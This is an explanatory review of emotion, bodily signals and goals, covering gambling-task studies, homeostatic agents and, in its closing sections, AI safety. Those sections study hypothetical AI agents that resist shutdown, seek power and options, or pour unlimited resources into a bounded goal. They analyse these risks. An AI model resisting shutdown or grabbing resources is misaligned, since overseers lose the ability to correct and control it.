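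The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls instead explains emotion in terms of goals. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he describes emotions as states that arise when a person gets or misses a reward or punishment that is guiding action. A reward is anything an animal will work for, such as food, praise or money. Rolls adds that once an action has become a habit, people can perform it with little emotion and little change in heart rate. Reasoning can also supply goals that differ from those of the emotional systems.

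The theories lead to different expectations about people whose brains receive weaker signals from the body.

| Theory | What the body contributes to choice | Expected effect of weaker signals |
|---|---|---|
| James and Lange | The feeling that people later remember | Weaker emotions, with no clear prediction about choice |
| Damasio | Markers that rule options in or out | Worse choices under uncertainty, unless the as-if loop compensates |
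| Seth | Errors that call for action | Poorer estimates of the body's state, with more reliance on predictions |
| Barrett | Feelings that concepts turn into emotions | Less distinct feelings, though learned concepts could still guide choice |
| Rolls | Some of the rewards and punishments that people act for | Little change, if the brain still represents how good the outcome is |

### The Iowa gambling task

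Damasio developed his hypothesis to explain the behaviour of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. One of them, known as EVR, lost this region on both sides because of a brain tumour. He scored normally or better on tests of intelligence and memory, but he could no longer plan ahead and chose unsuitable friends and business partners. According to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), early case studies of such patients also described blunted emotion and inappropriate social behaviour.

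Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa designed a card game to reproduce the problem in the laboratory. A player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and picks 100 cards from four decks. Every card in decks A and B wins $100, and every card in decks C and D wins $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. In deck B, one card in ten costs $1,250, so ten cards lose $250 overall. In deck D, one card in ten costs only $250, so ten cards gain $250 overall. Deck A has the same long-run result as B, and C the same as D, but their penalties are smaller and more frequent. Players know that some decks are worse than others but have to find out which.

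Dunn and colleagues review the Iowa group's results. In the first study, 44 healthy people gradually moved to the winning decks, while six patients kept preferring the losing ones. The researchers then measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, in seven patients and in healthy players. Both groups reacted after wins and losses. The healthy players also began to react before picking a card, more strongly for the losing decks, but the patients never did. The Iowa group took this anticipatory reaction to be a somatic marker.

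In a third study, the researchers stopped ten healthy players and six patients every ten cards to ask what they understood. The healthy players began to favour the winning decks before they could explain why, and about 30% never could explain it. Half of the patients worked out which decks were bad and still chose badly, so knowing what their actions led to didn't control what they did.

### Other explanations of the patients' choices

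Later experiments suggested that players don't need gut feelings to do well. Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked 20 healthy players more specific questions after every 20 cards. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and they knew this more reliably than they acted on it. Another 20 players who heard only the original questions performed equally well, so the more detailed questions had not revealed which decks were better. If players already know which decks are risky, that knowledge may cause their sweating.

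The patients may also do badly because they have trouble changing their minds. In the original game, the losing decks look best at first because their large wins come before the heavy penalties. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the opening cards so that the losing decks had no early advantage, and the patients then did as well as healthy people. If the patients had been unable to take future losses into account, this change should not have helped. Fellows (2007), in *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, suggests that the patients have more basic trouble adjusting to feedback. Bechara et al. (2005) object that this doesn't explain why some patients understand the game and still play badly. They also note that many patients do very well in a card-sorting test that requires them to switch rules. Dunn and colleagues reply that the brain may have more than one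 system for controlling behaviour, so a patient could know the right answer while a different system kept producing the wrong choice.

Some patients may not care enough about losing. Fellows and Farah found that people with this damage discounted delayed rewards normally but thought less far ahead about their own futures, and the more apathetic patients thought the least far ahead. Not caring enough would be a problem with having goals as well as with choosing between them. But these patients have damaged brains and largely intact bodies, so the finding doesn't show that their problem is a lack of signals from the body.

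### Bodily signals and choice in healthy people

The meaning of the skin reactions is also unclear. When another group changed the game so that the winning decks had the larger wins and penalties, players reacted more strongly before picking from the winning decks. This suggests that the reaction reflects how much is at stake rather than whether the choice is bad. In a study of 96 students playing a modified game, only the best-performing third reacted differently to good and bad decks, though the middle third also learned to play well.

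Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined results from healthy players in 20 studies with 1,364 participants. Across 15 studies, players with stronger anticipatory reactions tended to do better (*r* = 0.22), which accounts for about 5% of the variation in performance. Across eight studies, the difference between reactions to good and bad decks was smaller (*r* = 0.10). Both effects may be overestimates, because the researchers found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

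Comparing players with one another can also be misleading. A player who pays close attention may sweat more throughout the game and also win more, even if these reactions don't influence any choices. In *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025) therefore compared each player's reactions with that player's own average, using 4,900 choices by 49 people. When a reaction was one standard deviation above the player's average, the odds that the next card came from a risky deck were 14% higher. The link seemed to hold mainly in the first 30 cards, although the evidence that it changed during the game was weak (*p* = 0.07). Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues think the reaction may be an early warning that players don't yet follow, but it could equally be excitement about a large win.

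Researchers have also tested whether people who sense their bodies more accurately make better choices. In *Interoceptive accuracy is associated with benefits in decision making in children*, Pollatos, Mönkemöller and colleagues (2023) tested 1,454 children aged 6 to 11. Those who perceived their heartbeats more accurately made more advantageous choices in the gambling task, but a child who concentrates well might do better at both. Interoception is also difficult to measure. In *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments*, Adams, Palmer and colleagues (2026) conclude that another common test, in which people judge whether tones coincide with their heartbeats, is a poor measure of accuracy.

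The body can also influence when people act. *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* describes experiments in which people who could press a key whenever they liked were more likely to do so while breathing out. Breathing made no such difference when they had to respond to an external cue. It may therefore affect when people act on a goal they already have, but this doesn't make it the source of the goal.

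### People with less feedback from the body

Patients who have lost some bodily feedback provide a more direct test, because the experimenter doesn't have to guess what a skin reaction means. In pure autonomic failure, which begins in middle age, the nerves that control automatic responses such as sweating and heart rate degenerate, so the body no longer responds normally to excitement or danger. Heims, Critchley and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, found that patients were unimpaired on the gambling task, on recognizing emotional faces and on tests of social understanding, and did worse only on a test of attributing emotions.

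Only six patients played the gambling game, but Dunn and colleagues report that these patients chose the winning decks more often than healthy people did, so the small sample can't explain away the result. The as-if loop doesn't easily explain it either, because brain scans of 15 patients with the disorder showed less grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate, two regions that help to represent the body. But Heims and colleagues point out that the patients still had feedback from their muscles. The patients may also have relied on responses they learned before they fell ill.

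A spinal cord injury cuts off signals that reach the brain through the cord. North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, tested people with complete tetraplegia from an injury at the sixth vertebra of the neck and expected them to make riskier choices than healthy people. The two groups did not differ significantly in the cards they chose or the money they won. Signals from the patients' bodies could still reach the brain through hormones and through the vagus nerve, which connects the brain to the heart, lungs and gut without passing through the spinal cord.

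Two findings fit Damasio's hypothesis better, though neither is strong. The Iowa group reported that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces signals from the body's nerves, played slightly worse than healthy people, but by the time of Dunn and colleagues' review the group had published this only in conference abstracts. In another study, people with epilepsy played the game twice, once while an implant stimulated their vagus nerve without their knowledge. They improved over the course of the game with stimulation and got worse over the one without it, but their overall scores did not differ between the two.

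Dunn and colleagues object that defenders of the hypothesis can explain almost any negative result by pointing to an intact route from body to brain or to the as-if loop. This is a fair criticism of the hypothesis as a scientific theory, but the intact routes do exist, and no study has tested a person whose brain receives nothing from the body.

### What the patients show about goals

People with autonomic failure or a spinal injury can follow an instruction to win money in a card game, give up larger immediate wins and stay with a better strategy over 100 cards. They also make and carry out plans in daily life. So people don't need a full set of bodily signals to pursue a goal. The simplest reading is that these signals add weight to some options, perhaps by making a risk feel urgent, but aren't what makes an outcome a goal.

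However, the gambling task is not a test of goal-directed action in Dickinson and Balleine's sense, because a player might come to choose the winning decks out of habit. Outcome devaluation would be a better test, for example in patients with autonomic failure who had learned to press a key for an unfamiliar food.

Rats that have eaten a food while hungry can use that experience later, but they have no such experience with an unfamiliar food. The patients may similarly rely on values they learned before their illness or injury, when their bodies were intact. They had spent years being hungry, cold and frightened, and learning how money could help. Their results therefore can't show whether someone who had never received signals from a body would develop goals.

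The patients also still have needs. A person with a severed spinal cord can starve, and hormones still signal to her brain that she hasn't eaten. Only the feedback about those needs is weaker, so the results, like those of the animal experiments, are not evidence for or against the constitutive claim.

### Seth's view of life and consciousness

On Seth's account of interoceptive inference, the brain makes predictions about the body to keep it alive, and emotions, moods and the basic feeling of being alive are how this regulation feels from the inside. The regulation extends down to the metabolism of single cells, and software has nothing comparable. Seth therefore thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive and that today's AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, although he doesn't claim to have proved it.

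This is a claim about experience, and Seth accepts that a machine could become highly intelligent without feeling anything. Concluding that such a machine has no goals requires the further premise that only conscious systems can have goals. The self-maintenance view doesn't provide this premise, because it counts a bacterium as an agent whether or not the bacterium feels anything. The animal tests don't provide it either, because they test what controls an action rather than what it is like to perform it.

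The patient studies don't supply it either, since every patient was conscious. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* argues that even something like emotion can exist without feelings, because patterns inside the language model Claude influence its choices much as emotions influence ours. If Seth is right, an AI system that works towards an outcome for days and fails will feel no disappointment, but on Butlin's or Dennett's account, the outcome could still have been its goal.

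## Experiments with artificial agents given internal needs

Engineers can build the same artificial agent with and without needs and compare the two, which is not possible in experiments on animals or patients. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argue for giving machines needs of their own. Researchers often describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. An organism's overarching goal is to stay alive, and its feelings reflect how well that is going. Man and Damasio suggest that a machine that had to look after its own condition might also care about what it does.

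Man and Damasio propose building machines with internal needs from soft, vulnerable materials, and cite work on electronic skins that locate damage and on materials that heal themselves. A robot with such a skin could register a cut, protect the damaged arm and do lighter work until the arm healed. Man and Damasio predict that these machines would have an equivalent of feelings, would work better across a range of environments, and would help researchers study consciousness. The prediction about performance is the easiest to test, because it doesn't require agreement on what counts as a feeling. Most tests since then have represented the body with numbers in a simulation instead of building a soft one.

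### A classifier that adjusts its own learning

In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Neven tried the idea on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The variable at risk was the network's learning rate, which determines how much it changes after each example. At regular intervals, for instance every 100 images, the network could "ingest" the current digit or leave it. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised the learning rate, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 lowered it. The network first tested two copies of itself on recent images, one with its present learning rate and one with the rate it expected after ingesting the digit. It ingested the digit only if the second copy was more accurate.

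The researchers made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that every 0 might suddenly be labeled 9, for example. Without swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than one that adjusted its own. With a swap every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-adjusting network kept improving. A network whose learning rate varied at random had very uneven results.

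This fits the prediction about changing environments, but the network was hardly vulnerable. Man and colleagues argue that misreading a digit is dangerous because the digit's real effect will differ from the expected one. In their published pseudocode, however, the learning rate always changes by the expected amount, even when the network misreads the digit. In effect, the network tries small changes to its learning rate and keeps the ones that improve its accuracy. This is a sensible way to tune a network, but it would work equally well without being described as a need. The learning rate also has no preferred range and doesn't run down by itself, so it fails the four-part test for a drive. Man and colleagues didn't compare their method with standard optimizers such as Adam, which also adapt the size of each change.

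### Sharing a partner's need

Man and colleagues recognised that robots built to preserve themselves could be dangerous, and suggested that such robots should also be able to share the feelings of others. Yoshida and Man tested a simple version of this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). They took the idea for their first simulation from capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh.

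One agent, the possessor, has food that the other, the partner, can't reach. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The possessor can eat the food or pass it to the partner. The possessor's own drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. The simulation ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

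Yoshida and Man trained the possessor by homeostatic reinforcement learning under four conditions:

- **No empathy:** the possessor senses only its own energy, and only its own energy affects its drive.
- **Observation:** it also senses the partner's energy, but its drive stays the same.
- **Coupling:** it can't sense the partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive is added to its own.
- **Both:** it senses the partner's energy, and its drive includes half of the partner's.

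Possessors helped their partners only when the two were coupled. Possessors that only observed their partner rarely passed food, and their simulations stayed short. Coupled possessors sustained both agents, but they passed food far more often than necessary because they couldn't tell when the partner was hungry. Possessors that were coupled and could also observe their partner passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

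In a second simulation, the possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions. Each agent's energy had a set point of 0, fell by 0.003 per step and rose by 0.1 with each meal. The simulation ended if either agent's energy went above 1 or below −1. Yoshida and Man also made the partner's energy harder to detect. Each agent had an outward "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. Because the possessor knew its own energy, it could learn to decode its own expressions and then use the same decoder on its partner's. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived over 20 runs. The ranges cover two versions of the observation, one with the raw expression and one with the decoded energy.

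| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Coupling | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats survives about 333 steps, so the possessors that only observed their partners gave almost no help. Coupling helped even when the decoder was untrained and gave a distorted estimate of the partner's energy. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and do not yet have an explanation.

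The main result follows almost directly from the rewards. The partner's drive is the square of its energy, so if its energy is −0.5, being fed lowers its drive from 0.25 to about 0.16. Yoshida and Man multiply changes in drive by 100, and the possessor gets half of that, so its reward is about 4.5. Feeding a partner that is already at its set point gives the possessor a reward of −0.5. Coupling therefore rewards the possessor for feeding a hungry partner, whereas observation lets it detect the partner's hunger but gives it no reason to act. Yoshida and Man had worked out before training that a possessor whose reward depends only on its own energy should always eat.

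Yoshida and Man didn't test a possessor that was rewarded directly for feeding a hungry partner, so their experiment can't show whether sharing a need works better than an ordinary reward for helping. It does show that an agent with needs doesn't start to help others just because it can detect their needs. The more original finding is that an agent can learn to read another's state from its own if both express their states in the same way, a condition that a robot caring for people could not rely on.

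### Foraging with several needs

Several simulated agents have learned to forage with no reward except a reduction in drive. Laurencon and colleagues built an agent that moves around a square containing two resources. It senses how far each internal variable is from its set point, but at first it doesn't know how its body or surroundings will respond to its actions. In an earlier model by other researchers, the designers told the agent which need was most important. Laurencon and colleagues' agent had to learn this itself, and it learned to keep both variables near their set points. In Yoshida and colleagues' 2021 comparison of reward definitions, agents that controlled their movements at a low level also learned adaptive behaviour from a homeostatic objective alone.

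Needs can also guide what an agent pays attention to. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, used active inference instead of reward learning. Their agent has to survive for 60 steps on a grid of 36 squares. It dies if it runs out of food or water. Standing in water gradually suffocates it, which can't kill it but which it prefers to avoid. The agent has four unreliable internal gauges, including a dummy that measures nothing. One version of the agent reads every gauge correctly 65% of the time. Another reads the gauge for its most urgent need correctly 90% of the time and the others about 57% of the time, so its total accuracy is the same.

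Over 11 layouts, the agent that focused on its most urgent need survived 41% of trials, compared with 20% for the agent that spread its attention evenly. An agent that focused on its least urgent need did worse than both. Even a planner that knew exactly how the environment worked survived only about 66% of the time. No agent survived when one of the resources was six squares away. On some easy layouts, an agent that always focused on hunger did as well as one that focused on its most urgent need. But when the more urgent need alternated between hunger and thirst, switching focus to match raised survival by 23.5 percentage points over always focusing on hunger.

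The experiment was well controlled, but every agent in it had the same needs, so it tests how agents use needs and can't show what having them adds. Grimbly and colleagues also programmed the rule for choosing a gauge instead of letting the agent learn it. The agent might do equally well if an urgent need counted for more in its plans. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) aims to distinguish the effect of this weighting from that of sharper sensing, using a harder version of the task where lack of oxygen can also kill the agent.

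Researchers have given physical robots simpler needs. *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* describes Mini, a social robot with simulated hunger, thirst, boredom and fatigue. The researchers trained its decision system in simulation and then ran it on the robot for 300 time steps. Mini's well-being score rose from 50 to around 90 out of 100. The score couldn't reach 100 because Mini could correct only one deficit at a time while the others grew. Man and Damasio had in mind damage that could break a robot, but Mini was keeping four numbers in balance, and a bad score wouldn't break it.

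Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, tested different kinds of simulated pleasure in a robot that had to maintain itself. Some kinds depended on satisfying the robot's needs and others didn't. Even pleasure unrelated to needs helped the robot stay within its limits and made its behaviour more flexible. So a signal that doesn't measure an agent's needs can still help the agent meet them.

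### Comparisons with ordinary rewards

A homeostatic reward usually makes the value of an outcome depend on the agent's state, and it also signals which events matter. An agent that is rewarded only for completing a long task may never find the solution by chance, so almost any extra information will help it. To find out whether the homeostatic form itself helps, researchers have to compare a homeostatic reward with another reward that gives the agent the same information.

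Metoyer came closest to this, in a study mainly about agents that can reset their own needs. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Of the 20 agents rewarded only for finishing, 11 learned to solve the task reliably. Another 20 also had needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors, and all of them learned to solve it reliably. In a second, similar task, every agent succeeded, but those with needs typically found their first solution sooner.

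The needs gave the agents information about useful steps toward the goal, so Metoyer also trained agents whose needs didn't grow back. Each need started at 0.5, and the drive was the sum of the squared needs, so picking up the key earned a reward of 0.25 once and nothing after that. These agents first solved the task after a median of 283,424 steps, compared with 311,832 for agents whose needs grew back, and the difference was not significant. If recurring needs create a useful sense of urgency, the agents without them should have learned more slowly. The benefit came from rewarding the intermediate steps. Agents that received a fixed reward once for each of those steps also learned the task.

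Metoyer then removed the needs related to keys and doors, leaving only the need for new views. When this need grew slowly, 11 of 20 agents solved the task, but none did when it grew four times as fast. With an ordinary novelty bonus, which had no set point, 17 of 20 succeeded.

These results count against the engineering claim that artificial drives make agents more capable, at least for tasks like this one. But the agents lost nothing if their needs went unmet, and the best route to the goal didn't depend on those needs. A homeostatic reward might be more useful when an agent has to keep switching between food, water and rest.

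To test this, researchers could give several agents the same body, the same internal sensors and the same risk of dying. One agent would earn a reward for reducing its drive, another would earn a fixed reward for each meal, and a third would earn one point for every step it stayed alive. If the third agent also learned to eat when hungry and rest when full, having a vulnerable body and sensing its state would be enough to explain this flexibility, without the drive formula. The drive reward might still speed up learning, because it gives feedback after every meal instead of only through a longer life.

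Some evidence suggests that flexible foraging doesn't require a drive-based reward. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes agents whose reward has no set point for energy. Instead, they seek the greatest possible variety of future actions and situations, so they avoid death, which would leave them no further options. They go straight to food when their energy is low and behave in varied ways otherwise.

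Calling something a need also doesn't make it a homeostatic drive. In *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, Kolonin and Krykov (2026) trained a program to play a simple ping-pong game with four "needs", called happiness, sadness, novelty and expectedness. Happiness is a reward for hitting the ball, and sadness is a penalty for missing it. The program learned more slowly, and sometimes not at all, when avoiding the penalty counted as much as earning the reward, because the penalties made it try fewer new moves. This is a useful finding about punishment, but neither happiness nor sadness involves an internal variable that has to stay in a range.

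### Proposals for machines that regulate themselves

*Interoceptive machine framework*, a review published in 2026, sets out a general design for a machine that tracks internal variables such as energy, temperature, wear and uncertainty, each with a preferred range. A reading counts as interoception only if it affects what the machine does, so a battery gauge that only displays a number doesn't qualify. The machine must also keep its variables in range when something disturbs them, adjust its behaviour as its uncertainty changes, and change its subgoals when its internal state deteriorates.

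In the proposed design, the reward at each step is

reward = task reward − *λ* × internal cost

The internal penalty rises as variables leave their ranges, and *λ* sets its weight. According to the framework, this could prevent success at a task from making up for serious internal damage. However, subtracting the penalty from the task reward doesn't guarantee that. If a task gives a reward of 10, the penalty for overheating is 6 and *λ* is 1, an agent still gains 4 by overheating. To prevent this, the designer would need a very large *λ*, a fixed limit on temperature or a penalty that grows without bound near the limit.

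Internal variables can also affect the policy directly by changing the temperature, *τ*, a number that controls how strictly the agent follows its estimates of which action is best. If an agent estimates that one action is worth 2 and another is worth 1, the odds of it choosing the better action are *e* to the power of 1/*τ*. It picks that action 73% of the time when *τ* is 1, 98% when *τ* is 0.25, and 56% when *τ* is 4. A low battery could lower *τ*, which would make the agent favour actions it already rates highly, or raise *τ*, which would make it search more widely for a charger. The framework allows both, so the designer would have to decide which suits the environment.

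This direct influence would continue after training, so a variable connected this way could meet the four-part test for a drive. The design as a whole is still a proposal. Its author doesn't claim that a machine built this way would have anything at stake, and uses words such as "meaning" only to refer to engineered relevance.

Christov-Moore and colleagues expect more from vulnerability. They think that it could lead machines to care for others, and argue roughly as follows:

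1. An agent that can be damaged and can die has to act to keep itself working.
2. Over a long life in an unpredictable world, the best way to do this is to keep many options open.
3. Other agents can add to these options or take them away, so it pays to understand them.
4. When agents depend on one another, protecting the others' options also protects one's own, and an agent may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

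Some researchers have proposed experiments with simulated agents whose bodies can fail. Low energy could blur an agent's vision, wear could weaken its motors, and damage could shrink its memory or limit its computation. They have not yet run these experiments, and they acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down.

The fourth step is the weakest, because it makes care depend on what the other agent can offer. Christov-Moore and colleagues list elderly care as one use for such machines. But a frail person may be unable to do anything for a robot, and a person with dementia may be too unpredictable for the robot to treat as part of itself.

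They cite Yoshida and Man's experiment in support, but there the helping came from a term that the researchers had added to the drive. A third simulation in that study is a better test, because both agents could move and either could need help. An agent that had an accident couldn't move until the other fed it, but without coupling the agents still didn't learn to help each other. This is only weak evidence against the idea that care arises from shared vulnerability, because the agents gave little weight to distant rewards. Accidents happened about once in 2,000 steps, and the agents' discount factor of 0.99 reduced the value of a reward 500 steps away to less than 1%, so a favour returned after the next accident would usually have come too late to matter.

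Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite an experiment with a pet and an agent that seeks varied futures. The agent represented the pet's state as part of its situation. It gave up some of its own freedom to let the pet move around more, without any explicit goal of helping. This result is closer to what their argument predicts. However, an agent that values variety in everything it represents already has a reason to let the pet move, so the result may not depend on the agent being vulnerable.

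### Regulating energy without a reward for it

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, plans to test whether agents will learn to regulate their energy without being directly rewarded for it. The agents would be predators hunting prey in a simulated world. Every action would use energy, and low energy would make movements weaker and less accurate. In one suggested formula, the size of the random error in each movement depends on the negative logarithm of the remaining energy. The error is zero at full energy, 0.69 at half and 2.3 at a tenth, unless the designer sets a lower maximum.

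In Belikov's world, eating would restore an agent's energy but earn no reward. Agents would instead earn reward for things like discovering something new or being able to predictably control what happens next. An agent with such a reward can get stuck playing with a single toy that it controls well. But in this world, it would eventually become too weak and clumsy to control the toy, and would have to look for food.

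The proposed measurements include average energy, time spent on toys, and the energy level at which an agent sets off towards prey. An agent might also chase prey because moving animals are interesting, so Belikov plans to compare moving prey with stationary food. In another control condition, energy would still fall but would no longer affect movement. If agents kept their energy up only when it affected their movement, they would be seeking food for the control it gave them.

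In that case, a need for food would have developed from a goal that wasn't about food, reversing the usual order. Belikov hasn't reported any results yet. A positive result would count against the idea that an agent will regulate its needs only if designers reward it for meeting them. It would be weaker evidence against the causal claim that goals arise only from drives, because the agents would still have bodies that run down, and rewarding them for control would indirectly reward them for maintaining those bodies.

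## Whether bounded needs make agents safer

Artificial needs haven't yet clearly made agents more capable than well-chosen ordinary rewards have, but they might still make agents safer. Some researchers hope that AI systems that can have enough of something, the way a rat can have enough food, would be less likely to take extreme actions.

### The case for goals with an upper limit

A standard example in AI safety is a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and eventually uses up everything else to do so. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, attributes this to a goal in which more is always better, so the machine has never done enough. Adding more goals doesn't help if the machine sums the results, because it can neglect the hard goals and push the easiest one to an extreme. Animals can't trade one need for another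 this way, because drinking twice as much doesn't make up for having no food, and too much of either is harmful.

Pihlakas proposes giving an agent several goals, each with a target, and scoring it by its squared distance from all of them:

score = −[*w*₁(target₁ − actual₁)² + *w*₂(target₂ − actual₂)² + …]

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … represent how important each goal is. The score is a weighted version of the drive in homeostatic reinforcement learning, with a minus sign in front. Suppose an agent is 6 units short of water and 2 units short of food, and both weights are 1. One unit of water raises its score by 36 − 25 = 11, but one unit of food raises it by only 4 − 1 = 3, so the agent drinks first. It turns to food once the two shortages are about equal. When it reaches both targets, its score is 0, the highest possible, and it can rest.

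The targets needn't concern the agent's body. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips would make about 100 and stop. Pihlakas argues that such an agent has little to gain from an extreme action, which would probably push some other variable away from its target. The agent should also be easier to correct, because once it is satisfied it has no strong reason to stop people from giving it new targets. Pihlakas would apply the same moderation to safety, because an agent with a strict rule against causing harm might spend all its resources checking that it had never harmed anyone.

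### What trained agents did in the benchmarks

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) tests whether agents can learn goals of this kind in a set of small simulated environments. Each environment is a grid of 25 squares with a wall around it. In the simplest one, food always earns points. In another, the agent senses how much food is in its body and loses points when it has too little or too much. Others add predators, gold and silver coins that the agent can collect without limit, or a need to drink. In one, food stops growing back if the agent eats it too quickly, and in another, two agents have to share a single food square.

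Pihlakas trained agents with three standard algorithms. One was DQN, which had earlier been used to train agents to play Atari games. The other two, PPO and A2C, adjust the agent's policy more directly. Pihlakas tried three network designs with each algorithm and trained each design from scratch 100 times, for about a million steps each time, then tested the agents on new layouts. For comparison, Pihlakas also tested an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules. The table gives average scores, with a range where the network designs differed.

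| Environment | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, the more the better | 1 | 20 | 4 to 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Food within a range | −91 | −92 to −91 | −92 | −92 | 8 |
| Food and drink within ranges | −182 | −184 to −182 | −185 to −184 | −185 | 16 |

DQN collected food as well as the hand-written rules did, so it could navigate. But when it had to keep its food level within a range, it did no better than an agent moving at random. PPO and A2C were poor at finding food in new layouts, which could explain their low scores in the other environments. However, when the layout was the same in training and testing, most of them became good at collecting food but still scored between −93 and −91 on keeping their food level in range. The best score with a fixed layout was −73, from one version of DQN.

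The hand-written rules show that the task is possible. The average scores combine the penalties for eating too little and too much, so we can't tell from them which mistake the agents made. An agent can also score well without behaving sensibly. Where food had to grow back, the random agent beat all the trained agents and even the hand-written rules. Pihlakas explains that the random agent took so long to find any food that food had spread all over the map.

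These results show that a designer can reward moderation and let an agent sense its own needs, and still not get a moderate agent. They don't refute the argument that a homeostatic agent would be safer, because none of the trained agents learned to regulate itself well.

### Unlimited effort for a limited goal

An agent with a modest goal may still take extreme measures to make sure it succeeds. *Mild optimization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes an imaginary AI system that gets a score of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car would not raise its score. But the system can never be certain that the first car is pink, so it can still improve its expected score by raising the probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. If using a little more energy always makes success slightly more likely, the system will use all the energy it can get.

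Pihlakas's formula has the same problem. Suppose an agent has made its 100 paperclips, but there is a 1% chance that thieves will take them all. The penalty for losing them is 100² = 10,000, so the expected penalty is 100. Guards who cut the risk to 0.1% reduce the expected penalty by 90, and a further tenfold cut in risk reduces it by 9. The gains shrink but never reach zero. The score also has an upper limit but no lower one, so a large enough threatened loss can outweigh everything else the agent cares about.

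One reply, based on what Pihlakas writes about balancing, is that guards take time and resources the agent needs for its other goals. This works for an agent with limited means, but a very capable agent might meet all its other needs with a fraction of its resources and put the rest into guards. To prevent this, the designer would have to make resource use one of the things the agent keeps within a range.

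Another option is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected result reaches a threshold, rather than a maximiser, which always looks for the best plan. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that this is less safe than it sounds, because becoming a maximiser is often an easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. One reader gave the example of Sally, who wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns that down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9 and average 8.5, while as a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and average 9. So before the coin toss, Sally can only reach her threshold by becoming a maximiser.

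This argument doesn't apply directly to Pihlakas's agent, because that agent always prefers to be closer to its targets. It is therefore already a maximiser rather than a satisficer, though the score it maximises has an upper limit. It could still build a helper that did nothing but protect the paperclips. A helper with the same range of needs as the agent would be no more dangerous than the agent itself, but the agent would need some reason to build that kind of helper.

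Several readers of Armstrong's essay disputed its argument. One thought that having several goals would help, since maximising one could ruin another. Armstrong replied that an agent can combine several thresholds into one by tracking only the goal that is doing worst, and then maximise that goal's score. The reader answered that an agent with many goals would be less likely to neglect things nobody had listed, because these are often tied to things on the list. That seems right, and it favours Pihlakas's use of many needs, although the agent could still neglect some unlisted things.

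Even a satisficer that never changes itself may tend to keep its options open. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome, while another leaves a choice of two. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some random order, and an agent picks at random among those worth at least 3, it will end up with one of the paired outcomes two-thirds of the time. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that satisficing agents, like optimal ones, have this kind of tendency. Staying switched on usually leaves more options open than being switched off. But the proof only covers most ways of assigning values to outcomes, so a designer might manage to choose one of the exceptions.

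Some designs avoid maximising altogether. A quantilizer, which *Mild optimization* describes as a partial solution, picks at random from something like the top 1% of outcomes, so it has no reason to turn itself into a maximiser. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that receives an acceptable range for each of several totals. A delivery robot, for example, might have to deliver 8 to 12 parcels a day on average while using 2 to 4 units of energy. It never adds the totals into a single score, and it uses separate performance and safety criteria to choose among acceptable plans. Since the ranges apply to averages, the robot gains nothing by making a result more certain. But a plan with an even chance of delivering 0 or 20 parcels also averages 10, so the separate criteria have to rule out reckless plans.

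### Wrong set points

A limit on a goal helps only if the target is a good one. If an agent heats a house to exactly 60 degrees and then stops, its goal is bounded, but nobody can live in the house. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which almost any goal defined by outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Under these conditions, the designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information to specify a safe goal. Each added target supplies some of this information by ruling out some bad outcomes, but even a hundred targets may be far too few. The paper also finds that limiting an agent's capabilities can prevent catastrophe. Its results apply to agents that actually optimise their goal, which today's trained systems may not do.

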